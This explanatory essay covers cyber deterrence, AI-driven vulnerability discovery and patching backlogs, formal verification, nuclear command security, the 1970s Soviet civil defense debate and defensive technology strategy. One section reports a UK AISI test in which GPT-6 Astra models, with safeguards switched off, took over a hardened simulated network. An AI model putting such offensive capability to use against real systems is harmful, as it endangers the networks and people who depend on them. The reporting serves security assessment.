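A state that plans to retaliate with a cyberattack also can't be sure the attack will work. The target may have repaired the flaw that the attack depends on, or have backup systems the attacker doesn't know about. Aerial photographs can show that bombs have destroyed a radar, but after a cyberattack commanders may still wonder whether the radar works. And the state can't easily prove beforehand that it could carry out its threat, because demonstrating the attack would show its rival what to repair.

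Smaller attacks happen all the time. The Stuxnet malware, which many people attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. A 2012 attack wrecked some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and a 2015 attack cut power to about 225,000 users in Ukraine for three to six hours. Nye writes that all of these could count as failures of deterrence, but that their effects on national security were modest.

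Richard Harknett, Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman conclude that deterrence is the wrong model for cyberspace. They argue that networks keep rivals in constant contact, and that a state can gain more from many small intrusions than from one big attack. In their view, a government that waits for an attack and then retaliates will steadily lose ground. It should instead hunt for intruders all the time, including in networks abroad, and disrupt their work before it reaches home. They call this "persistent engagement," and US Cyber Command adopted it in 2018. Harknett and Nye (2017) debated the question in a journal exchange, *Correspondence*. Nye (2019) later called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal," but still thought that governments could deter some attacks.

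If either view is right, a state that secured its networks would not carry out many more everyday intrusions than it does now, because fear of a cyber reply does little to prevent them. What prevents large attacks is less clear. No great power has yet blacked out another's cities, perhaps because such attacks are difficult, because the great powers have not been at war with each other, or because they fear a reply by other means.

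The argument is more convincing when a strong state attacks a weak one. Some analysts believe Iran disrupted American banks in 2012 and 2013 in retaliation for Stuxnet. Iran had few other ways to cause trouble inside the United States. If the banks had been unhackable, the United States could have sabotaged Iran's centrifuges without suffering even that retaliation.

### Replies outside cyberspace

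In 2015 Senator Angus King complained that the United States was fighting a cyberwar "with our hands tied behind our back." Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, answered that the country did not have to respond to a cyberattack with another one. Martin Libicki, an expert on cyberwar whom Nye cites, ranks possible responses by belligerence, from diplomatic and economic measures, through cyberattacks and physical force, to nuclear weapons.

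The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* describes the American position that a cyber operation counts as an armed attack if its consequences are serious enough, whatever tools the attacker used. A cyberattack that caused a blackout and killed thousands could therefore lead to a missile strike. A state with perfect network security but no missile shield would have no protection against that strike.

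Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves," meaning which side cares more and will take more risk. A country facing weeks without electricity after an attack would care a great deal, and its nuclear weapons would still work, so the attacker's secure networks would not make the attack safe.

For smaller attacks, losing the ability to retaliate in cyberspace matters more. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to launch missiles over a blackout that lasted an afternoon. Today the victim might respond by causing a similar blackout. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between something weaker, such as sanctions, and something more violent, such as an air strike. The secure state could get away with more if the victim usually chose sanctions, while air strikes would turn a dispute that might have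 stayed in cyberspace into a shooting war.

Economic ties would also restrain a state with unhackable networks. Nye points out that a Chinese attack on the American power grid would hurt China too, because the two economies depend on each other. But this restraint is weak for a state such as North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose.

### AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

A state that wants secure networks has to find the flaws in its software before its rivals do. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review of Anthropic's work by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic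 discovered 442 of the flaws published in 2026, or roughly 0.5 percent, which implies a total of about 90,000 by early November. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws.

Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to one of its strongest models to search important software for flaws. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) publicized this gap.

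These figures make repair look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It omits the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

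Even so, there is a backlog. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had checked only about 6,000. The volunteers who maintain open-source programs then have to decide which reports matter. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

AI can also write repairs, but they are not always good. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two models from earlier in 2026 on six serious flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair. Their repairs often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Newer models probably do better, but an engineer still has to check a repair before a power station installs it.

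Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks defenders will have trouble automating this work. He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success when it breaks in and loses little when it fails. A defender's AI gets no such signal, and a mistake on a live system may cause the outage the AI was meant to prevent. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that he concludes a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon's argument applies best to changes in running systems, since software companies can test a repair before anyone installs it.

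### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification lets engineers avoid hunting for flaws one at a time. They write down exactly what a program must never do, then prove mathematically that it never does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The method used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that many programs share. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so a mistake in compiling the program can't undermine them.

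The proofs are narrower than "unhackable" suggests. Some of them show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. They do not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, such as letting the wrong person log in. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only what its authors wrote in the specification, given their model of how the system works. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part.

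Proving that code has no memory errors is still a large gain for a state. These errors are among the most common ways into a computer, and a proof rules them out of that code permanently, including any that future AI might have found. A government could perhaps verify the most critical programs in its power grid within several years, but it could not verify every program on every connected machine.

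### A hardened network that AI broke into

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that even a carefully built network can be far from secure. It had designed a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of their target in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As of April, models had beaten only the institute's small, weakly defended network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so.

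The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Zorz also lists reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to intruders. One standard protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

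The absence of defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in earlier tests the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 percent on evasion, barely better than Sol's 51 percent, although it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws. A defender who watches the network closely may therefore still catch an intruder that can break in.

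A government might have tested its networks against Sol and repaired every flaw Sol found. On this evidence, it could have believed itself safe and been wrong as soon as a rival had GPT-6 Astra. A network is "unhackable" only relative to the attackers who have tried it. A leader planning an attack would therefore have to worry that a rival had a better model, or had gained access years earlier and never used it.

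On the other hand, a country can withstand a cyberattack with defenses that are far from perfect. If it has 3,000 power companies and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping intruders out, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 5 percent, and on average three fail. Those three failures might cause only local blackouts, whereas three nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe. The greater danger is that many companies use the same equipment, so one flaw could let intruders into hundreds of them at once.

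### The same tool finds a rival's flaws

An AI that searches a country's own software for flaws can also search a rival's, and the two countries often run the same programs. Whether rivals have reason to worry depends on what the government does with the flaws it finds.

A state that publishes a repair for a software flaw makes everyone who installs the repair safer and gives up its own chance to use the flaw. Nye mentions that a victim that publishes an anonymous attacker's code lets others patch the flaws the code exploits, in effect disarming the attacker without knowing who it is. A country that used AI to repair shared software and published the repairs would make large cyberattacks harder for all states, including itself.

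A state that finds a software flaw could repair its own copies without disclosing the flaw, and keep it for a later attack. Each discovery would make the state's own networks safer and its rivals' more exposed. Rivals can't count these secret flaws the way they can count missile interceptors from space.

Open repair can also give an advantage to countries that install repairs faster, even if they hide nothing, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers exploit 1,000 newly published flaws a year. A country that used all the affected software and took 100 days to install each repair would have about 270 of these flaws open at any time, compared with about 27 for a country that took 10 days.

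### Old equipment, suppliers and staff

Many intruders don't need a new flaw. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing passwords and keys left exposed. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that none of the weaknesses involved are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

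Volt Typhoon worked in a similar way. It often used real accounts and the administrative tools already on a network, so its activity looked like a technician's. It also hid its traffic by sending it through hundreds of old routers in American homes and small offices. Many of these routers no longer received updates from their makers, so better software would not have helped their owners. The FBI obtained a court order to delete the group's malware from the routers.

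Cutting a system off from the internet protects it only partially. Stuxnet reached centrifuges that had no internet connection. Nye explains that attackers can tamper with parts made abroad, recruit an employee or infect a device that someone unwittingly carries in. A Cyber Command official told Nye that almost every serious intrusion into American military networks had involved human error.

Because of these weaknesses, any large, open economy is unlikely to escape cyber retaliation completely, at least until it has replaced equipment that lasts for decades. A smaller or more centralized state might get closer. It could also prepare to recover from intrusions instead of trying to keep every intruder out, for example by stockpiling transformers and training crews to run power stations by hand. These measures would reduce the damage from an intrusion even if AI kept finding new ways in.

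### Securing nuclear command on all sides

Nuclear command and warning networks are a special case, because a state benefits when its rival's networks are secure as well as its own.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air defense command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Hackers might one day create such an alarm on purpose, or cause one by accident while spying. If they did this to Russia's warning system, Russia could launch missiles in response, and Americans could die because of a flaw in Russian software.

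A government that doubts its launch orders would get through has the same reasons to fire early or delegate the decision as one that fears losing its leaders. If it trusts its network to carry an order after an attack, it can wait. A rival that secured its own command network would therefore be less likely to start a war by mistake.

Intrusions can be dangerous even if the intruder only wants to spy. Nye notes that it is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether malicious code is meant for spying or sabotage. A government that found such code in its launch network during a crisis might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

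Winter-Levy also describes how AI might hack the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. An attacker could then learn the submarines' positions without searching the ocean. Preventing such hacks would protect a country's ability to retaliate.

Better security for these networks therefore does not threaten a rival the way a shield over cities does. The main objection comes from governments that want to be able to disarm an enemy, since they would lose one way of doing it. A leader who believed war was certain might prefer a rival whose launch orders could be blocked. But in every crisis that might still end peacefully, that leader would be relying on a frightened opponent not to launch while it still could.

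Nuclear networks are also more practical to secure than a national power grid because they are smaller and governments already keep important parts of them separate from other networks. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays orders to nuclear forces. Remote attackers had little way to reach this old equipment. Replacing such systems with modern, connected ones could make them easier to attack, so formal verification may be most valuable while governments are designing the replacements. A state could benefit from verifying its own systems without showing rivals the code or trusting their promises.

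## Can preparing to survive a war look like preparing to start one?

Spare transformers, shelters and evacuation plans help a country survive an attack, including retaliation for one it started. In the 1970s the Soviet Union spent far more on civil defense than the United States did, and some Americans concluded that its leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Others looked at much of the same evidence and thought the program was a precaution that probably wouldn't work very well.

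### The case for alarm

Leon Gouré had studied Soviet civil defense since the early 1960s. In *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy* (1963), written for RAND, he described a program meant to let the Soviet Union survive a long war and seek nuclear superiority while fighting it. For years few people outside the field took much interest. By the time his book *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976) came out, a reviewer could call the subject a "cause celebre" for some.

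Thomas K. Jones, a Boeing manager who had spent three years on the American delegation to the strategic arms talks, gave the most striking figures in testimony from November 1976, printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). He calculated that if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities before a war and the evacuees dug simple shelters, about 98 percent of the population would survive, even if the United States fired all its remaining weapons at the evacuation areas. He expected Soviet industry to recover in two to four years, compared with about 12 for the United States.

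Boeing tested Soviet methods of protecting factories. Its engineers packed machines in metal chips, covered them with soil and set off a nearby explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. A large grinding machine survived with a slight dent. A minibike withstood a blast pressure of 600 pounds per square inch, and the engineers dug it out and drove it away.

Jones expected that in some future crisis the Soviet Union would evacuate its cities and the United States, whose people would still be exposed, would make concessions. He thought this was more likely than war. In his view, Soviet civil defense had "effectively circumvented" the protection that Americans thought the ABM Treaty gave them.

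A group of outside experts known as Team B reached a similar conclusion a month later. The CIA's director had asked them to challenge the intelligence agencies' estimates, and the organizers deliberately chose people who were more pessimistic about Soviet strategy than the agencies were. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team, and Paul Nitze was one of its advisers.

In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B cited a Soviet manual's claim that civil defense could limit losses to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population. The team put the Soviet goal at fewer than 10 million casualties and saw no reason to doubt that the program would reach an acceptable level. It called the program an "unmistakable clue" to Soviet thinking, because a government that accepted mutual destruction would have little reason to spend so much on surviving. It also noted that the program had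 grown just as Soviet leaders could begin to expect a treaty limiting American interceptors.

Pipes made the argument publicly in July 1977, in the Commentary article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War." He argued that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people to wars, famine and purges since 1914 would not define unacceptable damage the way Americans did.

### What the intelligence agencies found

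In *Soviet Civil Defense*, their own review, finished in November 1976, the agencies conceded that the program was larger and better developed than they had believed. It had at least 50,000 full-time staff and many bunkers for leaders. But they found no crash program, no target date and no major change since about 1971. They thought Soviet leaders were probably not "highly optimistic" about how well civil defense would work against an unrestrained American attack.

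The agencies disagreed about the program's purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered it a prudent hedge that would not make Soviet leaders more willing to risk war. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force accepted the same facts but considered it an essential part of an effort to fight and survive a nuclear war.

A second CIA study followed in July 1978. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, summarizes its findings and puts the full-time staff at over 100,000. The CIA estimated that blast shelters could hold about 110,000 leaders, 12 to 24 percent of the workers at key economic sites, and at least 10 to 20 percent of all city dwellers. In *Shelters in Soviet war survival strategy*, Gouré estimated that shelters could hold 50 to 60 percent of people in the cities most likely to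 be targets. Some of the gap may exist because Gouré included basements, while the CIA counted only blast shelters.

Cost estimates varied just as widely. Team B put the cost at about $1 billion a year. Gouré thought shelters alone cost about 2 billion rubles. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs*, an earlier study, had put the whole program at one or two percent of Soviet defense spending.

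President Jimmy Carter's staff calculated that copying the Soviet civil defense program in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, roughly nine times what American governments were spending, according to the National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*. Three-quarters of that would pay for staff at American wages, so the figure exaggerates how much Soviet leaders were giving up for civil defense.

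### How many people would have died?

The CIA concluded in 1978 that a worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens. A few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut these casualties by more than half, and a week of preparation could reduce them to "the low tens of millions." Boeing and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which published its own study in December 1978, estimated only deaths. The table converts Boeing's percentages into numbers using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

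| Study | Assumptions | Soviet deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | City dwellers walk for a day and dig no shelters | 70 |
| Boeing | City dwellers walk for a day and dig shelters | 10 |
| Boeing | Full evacuation without fallout protection | 21 |
| Boeing | Full evacuation with improvised shelters | 5 |
| ACDA | Evacuation, and the United States does not aim at evacuees | 25 to 35 |
| ACDA | Evacuation, and the United States aims at evacuees | about 50 |
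| ACDA | Full evacuation, and the United States uses its reserve weapons on evacuees, exploding them at ground level | 70 to 85 |

ACDA's highest estimate is about 15 times Boeing's lowest, even though both assume that the evacuation works perfectly and that the United States then tries to kill the evacuees. Much of the difference comes from fallout. Jones assumed that practically everyone would dig an adequate shelter, while ACDA assumed that one-third to two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection. Explosions at ground level also produce far more fallout than explosions in the air.

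Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave Jones some support. American families with tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours. But digging is much harder in frozen or muddy ground, and much of the Soviet Union was frozen or muddy for a large part of the year. Jones's 98 percent is best understood as what might happen if everything went right.

### Mistakes in reading the evidence

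Much of the alarm came from treating manuals as evidence of what the Soviet Union could do. Fred Kaplan made this criticism in "The Soviet Civil Defense Myth" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1978). The Soviet plan assigned each city dweller to a particular collective farm, and farmers had lists of the people they would receive. But the intelligence agencies found no evidence that anyone was stocking the evacuation areas with essential supplies. The United States was also writing plans to evacuate its cities, and estimated that it would need about a year of intensive preparation to make them fully effective. A Soviet analyst who had only those plans could have overestimated what the United States could do in the same way.

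Americans had also overestimated Soviet shelters years earlier. When the United States was just starting a shelter program, Time's *Shelters on the Other Side* reported that the Soviet Union was equipping shelters for more than 30 percent of its population. The CIA's later figure was well below that, even though it covered only city dwellers.

Jones testified that the Soviet Union had put more than three-quarters of its new industry outside its large cities. That same month, the intelligence agencies reported that heavy industry was still concentrated in large urban areas and that 15 years of expansion elsewhere had done little to make industry as a whole less vulnerable. Both statements could be true, because new factories were only a fraction of all factories.

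Even if Soviet civil defense had worked, that would not have shown why Soviet leaders wanted it. In February 1977 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that shelters and evacuation could be effective in a small nuclear war with China, much as American officials had once planned a thin missile defense against China alone. The Soviet Union had also moved the people and industry of whole cities during the Second World War. A government with that experience might well prepare for another invasion or bombardment without planning to start a war.

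One change in the Soviet program fits fear of attack better than a plan for a first strike. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union put more effort into shelters inside cities and relied somewhat less on evacuation. Officials explained that a war might begin with little warning. A state planning to strike first can choose the date and evacuate beforehand, so it has less need of shelters that people can reach in minutes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the new shelters were for essential workers, whom the government would want to keep in the cities in any war.

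Jones and Team B also tended to assume that if the people survived, the state would too. Carter's staff expected a massive war to damage 70 to 90 percent of each side's main industrial targets, with or without civil defense. They noted that a large number of survivors could use up the remaining food and medicine and slow the recovery. ACDA concluded that the Soviet economy could not support many of the evacuees and the injured after an attack.

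Jones based his forecast of recovery partly on Hiroshima, where trains ran again two days after the bomb. Representative Parren Mitchell objected that one bombed city was not comparable to an all-out nuclear attack. Jones replied that Boeing had modeled the whole Soviet economy. But the model used recovery rates from the Second World War, when damaged places could get help from undamaged ones.

### What the alarmed side had right

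Soviet officers regarded civil defense as part of their strategy. *Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976) is the CIA's translation of a secret 1965 article by Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who then ran the Soviet civil defense program and emphasized its strategic role. He was writing for other officers, so the article is better evidence of what the military believed than a public manual would be. Team B was right that Soviet planners did not think about nuclear war the way McNamara did.

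The claim that civil defense limits damage was also right. Carter's staff estimated that 35 to 65 percent of Americans would survive the first effects of a massive war if they stayed where they were, and 60 to 90 percent if most of them left the cities. In a population of about 220 million, that 25-point difference is 55 million people. The staff expected 60 to 80 percent of Soviet citizens to survive even without an evacuation, mainly because the weapons that would hit the United States had greater explosive power.

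Evacuation is also expensive for an attacker to offset. Senator William Proxmire reminded Jones that critics had defeated missile defense by arguing that a rival could overcome it for a fraction of the cost. Jones agreed and said that large shelters inside cities had the same weakness, but that spreading people out did not, because the attacker would have to cover a much larger area. Carter's staff reached the same conclusion. They estimated that 50 to 70 percent of Americans would survive at first even if the Soviet Union aimed at evacuees, compared with 25 to 40 percent if it aimed at people still in the cities.

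Civil defense therefore matters most when few weapons arrive. If a first strike and a missile shield left a rival able to land five warheads, each killing 500,000 people in a crowded city, the attacker would expect 2.5 million deaths. Evacuating enough people beforehand to cut deaths by 80 percent would reduce that to 500,000. An evacuation would still save many lives against 1,000 warheads, but the country would be in ruins. Team B fairly criticized the agencies for judging each Soviet program separately and missing their combined effect.

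But an attacker can't evacuate its cities secretly. Proxmire asked why the United States would give the Soviet Union three days to empty its cities. Jones answered that bombing the evacuees would be suicidal, because it would kill the hostages on whom deterrence depended. He was certain that the United States would notice an evacuation at once. He also acknowledged that if Americans began evacuating before the Soviets finished, both sides would still be vulnerable. The United States could also send more submarines to sea and put its bombers on alert. The advantage Jones feared thus depended on the United States having no evacuation plan of its own, and he guessed that such a plan would cost less than $100 million to $200 million.

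### Carter's response and later evidence

Carter's staff considered four policies: dismissing civil defense as a myth, buying a modest amount as insurance, trying to give Americans the same chance of survival as Soviet citizens, and matching the Soviet program. In September 1978 Carter signed a directive calling for better protection, including plans to evacuate cities in a crisis, but continued to rely mainly on nuclear forces for deterrence. Little came of the directive, and Gouré complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets, unlike US, prepare civil populace for nuclear war* that the administration had not followed up. The same article reported that a group of 60 American physicians had told Carter and Brezhnev that "there is no effective civil defense."

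Team B had more influence on American targeting. One member later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the Carter administration at first rejected the team's conclusions. A later panel, appointed by the national security adviser, also found that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Carter then issued Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on striking Soviet leaders and military forces. American planners thus responded to Soviet efforts to survive a war partly by targeting the leaders whom the best shelters protected.

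The Reagan administration proposed a $4.2 billion civil defense program. In *The New Case for Civil Defense*, the Heritage Foundation argued that unequal protection was destabilizing and that similar protection on both sides would be safer. The foundation's reasoning resembled Jones's, but it also saw civil defense as protection against the warheads that would get past a missile shield.

Team B had warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983, but the Soviet Union neither attacked nor used its shelters to extract major concessions. That alone doesn't prove the warning wrong, since the United States was also strengthening its forces.

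Better evidence comes from former Soviet officials whom John Hines and colleagues interviewed for a Pentagon-sponsored study published in 1995. General Andrian Danilevich recalled a 1972 briefing on the likely results of an American first strike, including about 80 million Soviet deaths and the loss of 85 percent of industry. He said Brezhnev and Kosygin were visibly terrified. The briefing does not directly test Jones's scenario because it dealt with an attack on the Soviet Union rather than a war the country had prepared to start. But the leaders' reaction does not suggest that they expected civil defense to save them.

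The dispute over Team B has not fully ended. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the team for representing only one segment of opinion, although it agreed that the agencies' estimates needed improvement. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praised the team for exposing "mirror-imaging," the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. That habit is a real danger, but Team B's remedy was also risky, because analysts who assume that an opponent thinks very differently can mistake an ordinary precaution for a plan for war.

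### Telling resilience from preparation for war

Food reserves, vaccines, backup generators and hardened communications raise the same problem today, because each reduces the harm a rival could do. Most of them deserve little suspicion. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for most of their people, but nobody thinks they are planning a nuclear war, since neither has nuclear weapons. When a state does have nuclear weapons, several signs can help outsiders judge whether it is preparing to survive a war or to start one.

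| Sign | Suggests ordinary resilience | Suggests preparation for a planned war |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Steady work over many years | A sudden rush of costly measures that cannot last long |
| Secrecy | People know where to go and practice doing so | The government hides a whole program or lies about its purpose |
| Offensive forces | Little ability to disarm a rival | A growing ability to destroy or intercept a rival's weapons |
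| Who gets protection | The public, hospitals and utilities | Leaders, troops and arms factories first |
| Range of dangers | Storms, epidemics and accidents as well as attacks | One danger that the state itself might be about to create |

Timing is probably the most useful sign. A state can store grain for years, but it cannot leave its cities empty for long without crippling its economy, so an unexplained evacuation is a much stronger warning than a full granary. Many measures fall between these extremes. The Atomic Archive report lists stocking shelters, harvesting grain and protecting livestock among the things the Soviet Union might do before striking first, and notes that Americans could take them for precautions against an attack.

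Secrecy is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union published civil defense manuals but kept its detailed plans classified, and any government has good reason to hide where it stores emergency fuel or how its command network works. Hiding an entire program is more suspicious, particularly if the program is supposed to protect the public, because people can't use a shelter they don't know about.

A state's offensive forces show whether it could take advantage of its protection. The Soviet program did look dangerous by this test, since Soviet missiles were becoming more numerous and more accurate. But the United States was improving its missiles too. An analyst who applies the test only to the other side will conclude that almost any adversary is planning a war.

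The Soviet program protected leaders first, which also made it look like preparation to start a war. But protected leaders can order retaliation as well as a first strike, so how to interpret their bunkers depends on the other signs.

The range of dangers a measure protects against is especially useful for judging biodefense. Broad disease surveillance and large stocks of common medicines help in any epidemic. But if a government quietly vaccinated its soldiers against one rare disease, with no outbreak and no known threat from another country, its neighbors would have reason to ask whether it intended to spread that disease. The same vaccination would look far less alarming if the government announced it, explained the risk and offered doses abroad.

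Backup power for hospitals and water pumps is among the least threatening preparations. It saves lives in a storm as well as in a cyberattack, and a government has no reason to hide it. A rival should worry more if the same government suddenly moved its leaders into bunkers, shut its factories and sent its missile submarines to sea, although even then the government might be expecting an attack rather than planning one.

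## Is a defensive technology always safe to develop?

Vaccines and backup generators save lives whether a disaster is natural or deliberate, so some people who fear dangerous new technologies want inventors to concentrate on protective ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy differential technology development, which means slowing down technologies that could cause a catastrophe and speeding up those that reduce the danger. The order of invention matters even if nobody can stop a dangerous invention forever, because a vaccine that exists before someone engineers a new virus will save far more people than one that arrives two years later.

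*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI speeds up its own development, offensive abilities may arrive before the defenses against them. That makes a head start for defense more valuable. But developing defenses first works only if people can tell which technologies reduce danger, and even a defensive technology such as a missile shield may increase it.

### The case for building defenses first

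In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack without giving more power to central authorities. Examples include better protection against disease, hacking and misinformation. He admires the defenses that protect democratic Switzerland, but not the castles that protected feudal lords.

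Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. People who live in constant danger because attack is easy may accept a strong protector who stays in power permanently. But a government that centralizes control for safety can itself become a danger. He therefore prefers tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time a new virus spreads, but buildings filter their air, pocket devices can detect the virus within a day or so of its identification, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay home when they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months.

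None of these measures has to work perfectly. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters cut that to 1.5, masks and testing need to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. Together the measures would block about two-thirds of infections. A missile shield that stopped the same share of 1,000 warheads would still let more than 300 through.

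The case for defensive acceleration is strongest when the threat comes from pandemics, terrorists or criminals. A natural virus may evolve, but a vaccine can't start an arms race with it. Terrorists may be hard to find or willing to die, so threatening to punish them often fails and governments have to block their attacks instead. Terrorists and criminals will look for ways around a new defense, but taking away their ability to do harm doesn't make any peaceful country less safe.

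Inventing a defense is not enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that better cybersecurity helps defenders only if companies invest in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

Defenses may also come too late. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his earlier writing on the subject came from AI safety researchers, who argued that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. He would apply these limits equally to every country. He considers it risky for the United States to race for a decisive lead in AI and then force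 China to accept limits, as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed.

### When one state's safety threatens another

Protection is more complicated between rival states. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in 1978, in an influential account of the "security dilemma," in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends mainly on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also help it attack. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

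| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive forces look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Arming threatens others, and striking first pays. | A milder dilemma. Arming worries others, but adds more to a state's own safety than it takes from theirs. |
| **Defensive forces look different** | States can protect themselves without threatening others, but aggression may still succeed. | Doubly safe. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

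Jervis thought most of history resembled the world in the upper right. Europe before the First World War came closest to the upper left, because leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. They underestimated how much trenches and fortifications helped the defender. Jervis thought that if they had understood this, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds. Mistaken beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as the weapons.

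Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis argued that two secure second-strike forces have much the same effect as strong defenses, because they are relatively cheap and both sides can have them at the same time. He counted city defenses, including shelters, as mainly offensive because they would weaken the other side's deterrent.

Jervis thought the safest nuclear world was one in which each superpower relied on missile submarines that the other could not find, and neither took the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously. If navies learned to find the submarines, attack would gain the advantage. Jervis thought this unlikely, but Pimpale expects AI to make it possible.

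States sometimes agree to leave something undefended because defending it would also help them attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Fortified bases there would have protected American territory but also made it easier to attack Japan. The bargain made both countries safer for a time. But it could not restrain Japan once its leaders wanted to conquer Southeast Asia, and no similar agreement would restrain a state determined to expand.

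### Putting a number on the balance

Critics of this theory complained that nobody had properly defined the balance between offense and defense, let alone measured it. In response, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If the ratio is 3:1 and the defender spends $10 billion, the attacker must spend $30 billion to take the territory. Nitze's cost test made a similar comparison for missile defense.

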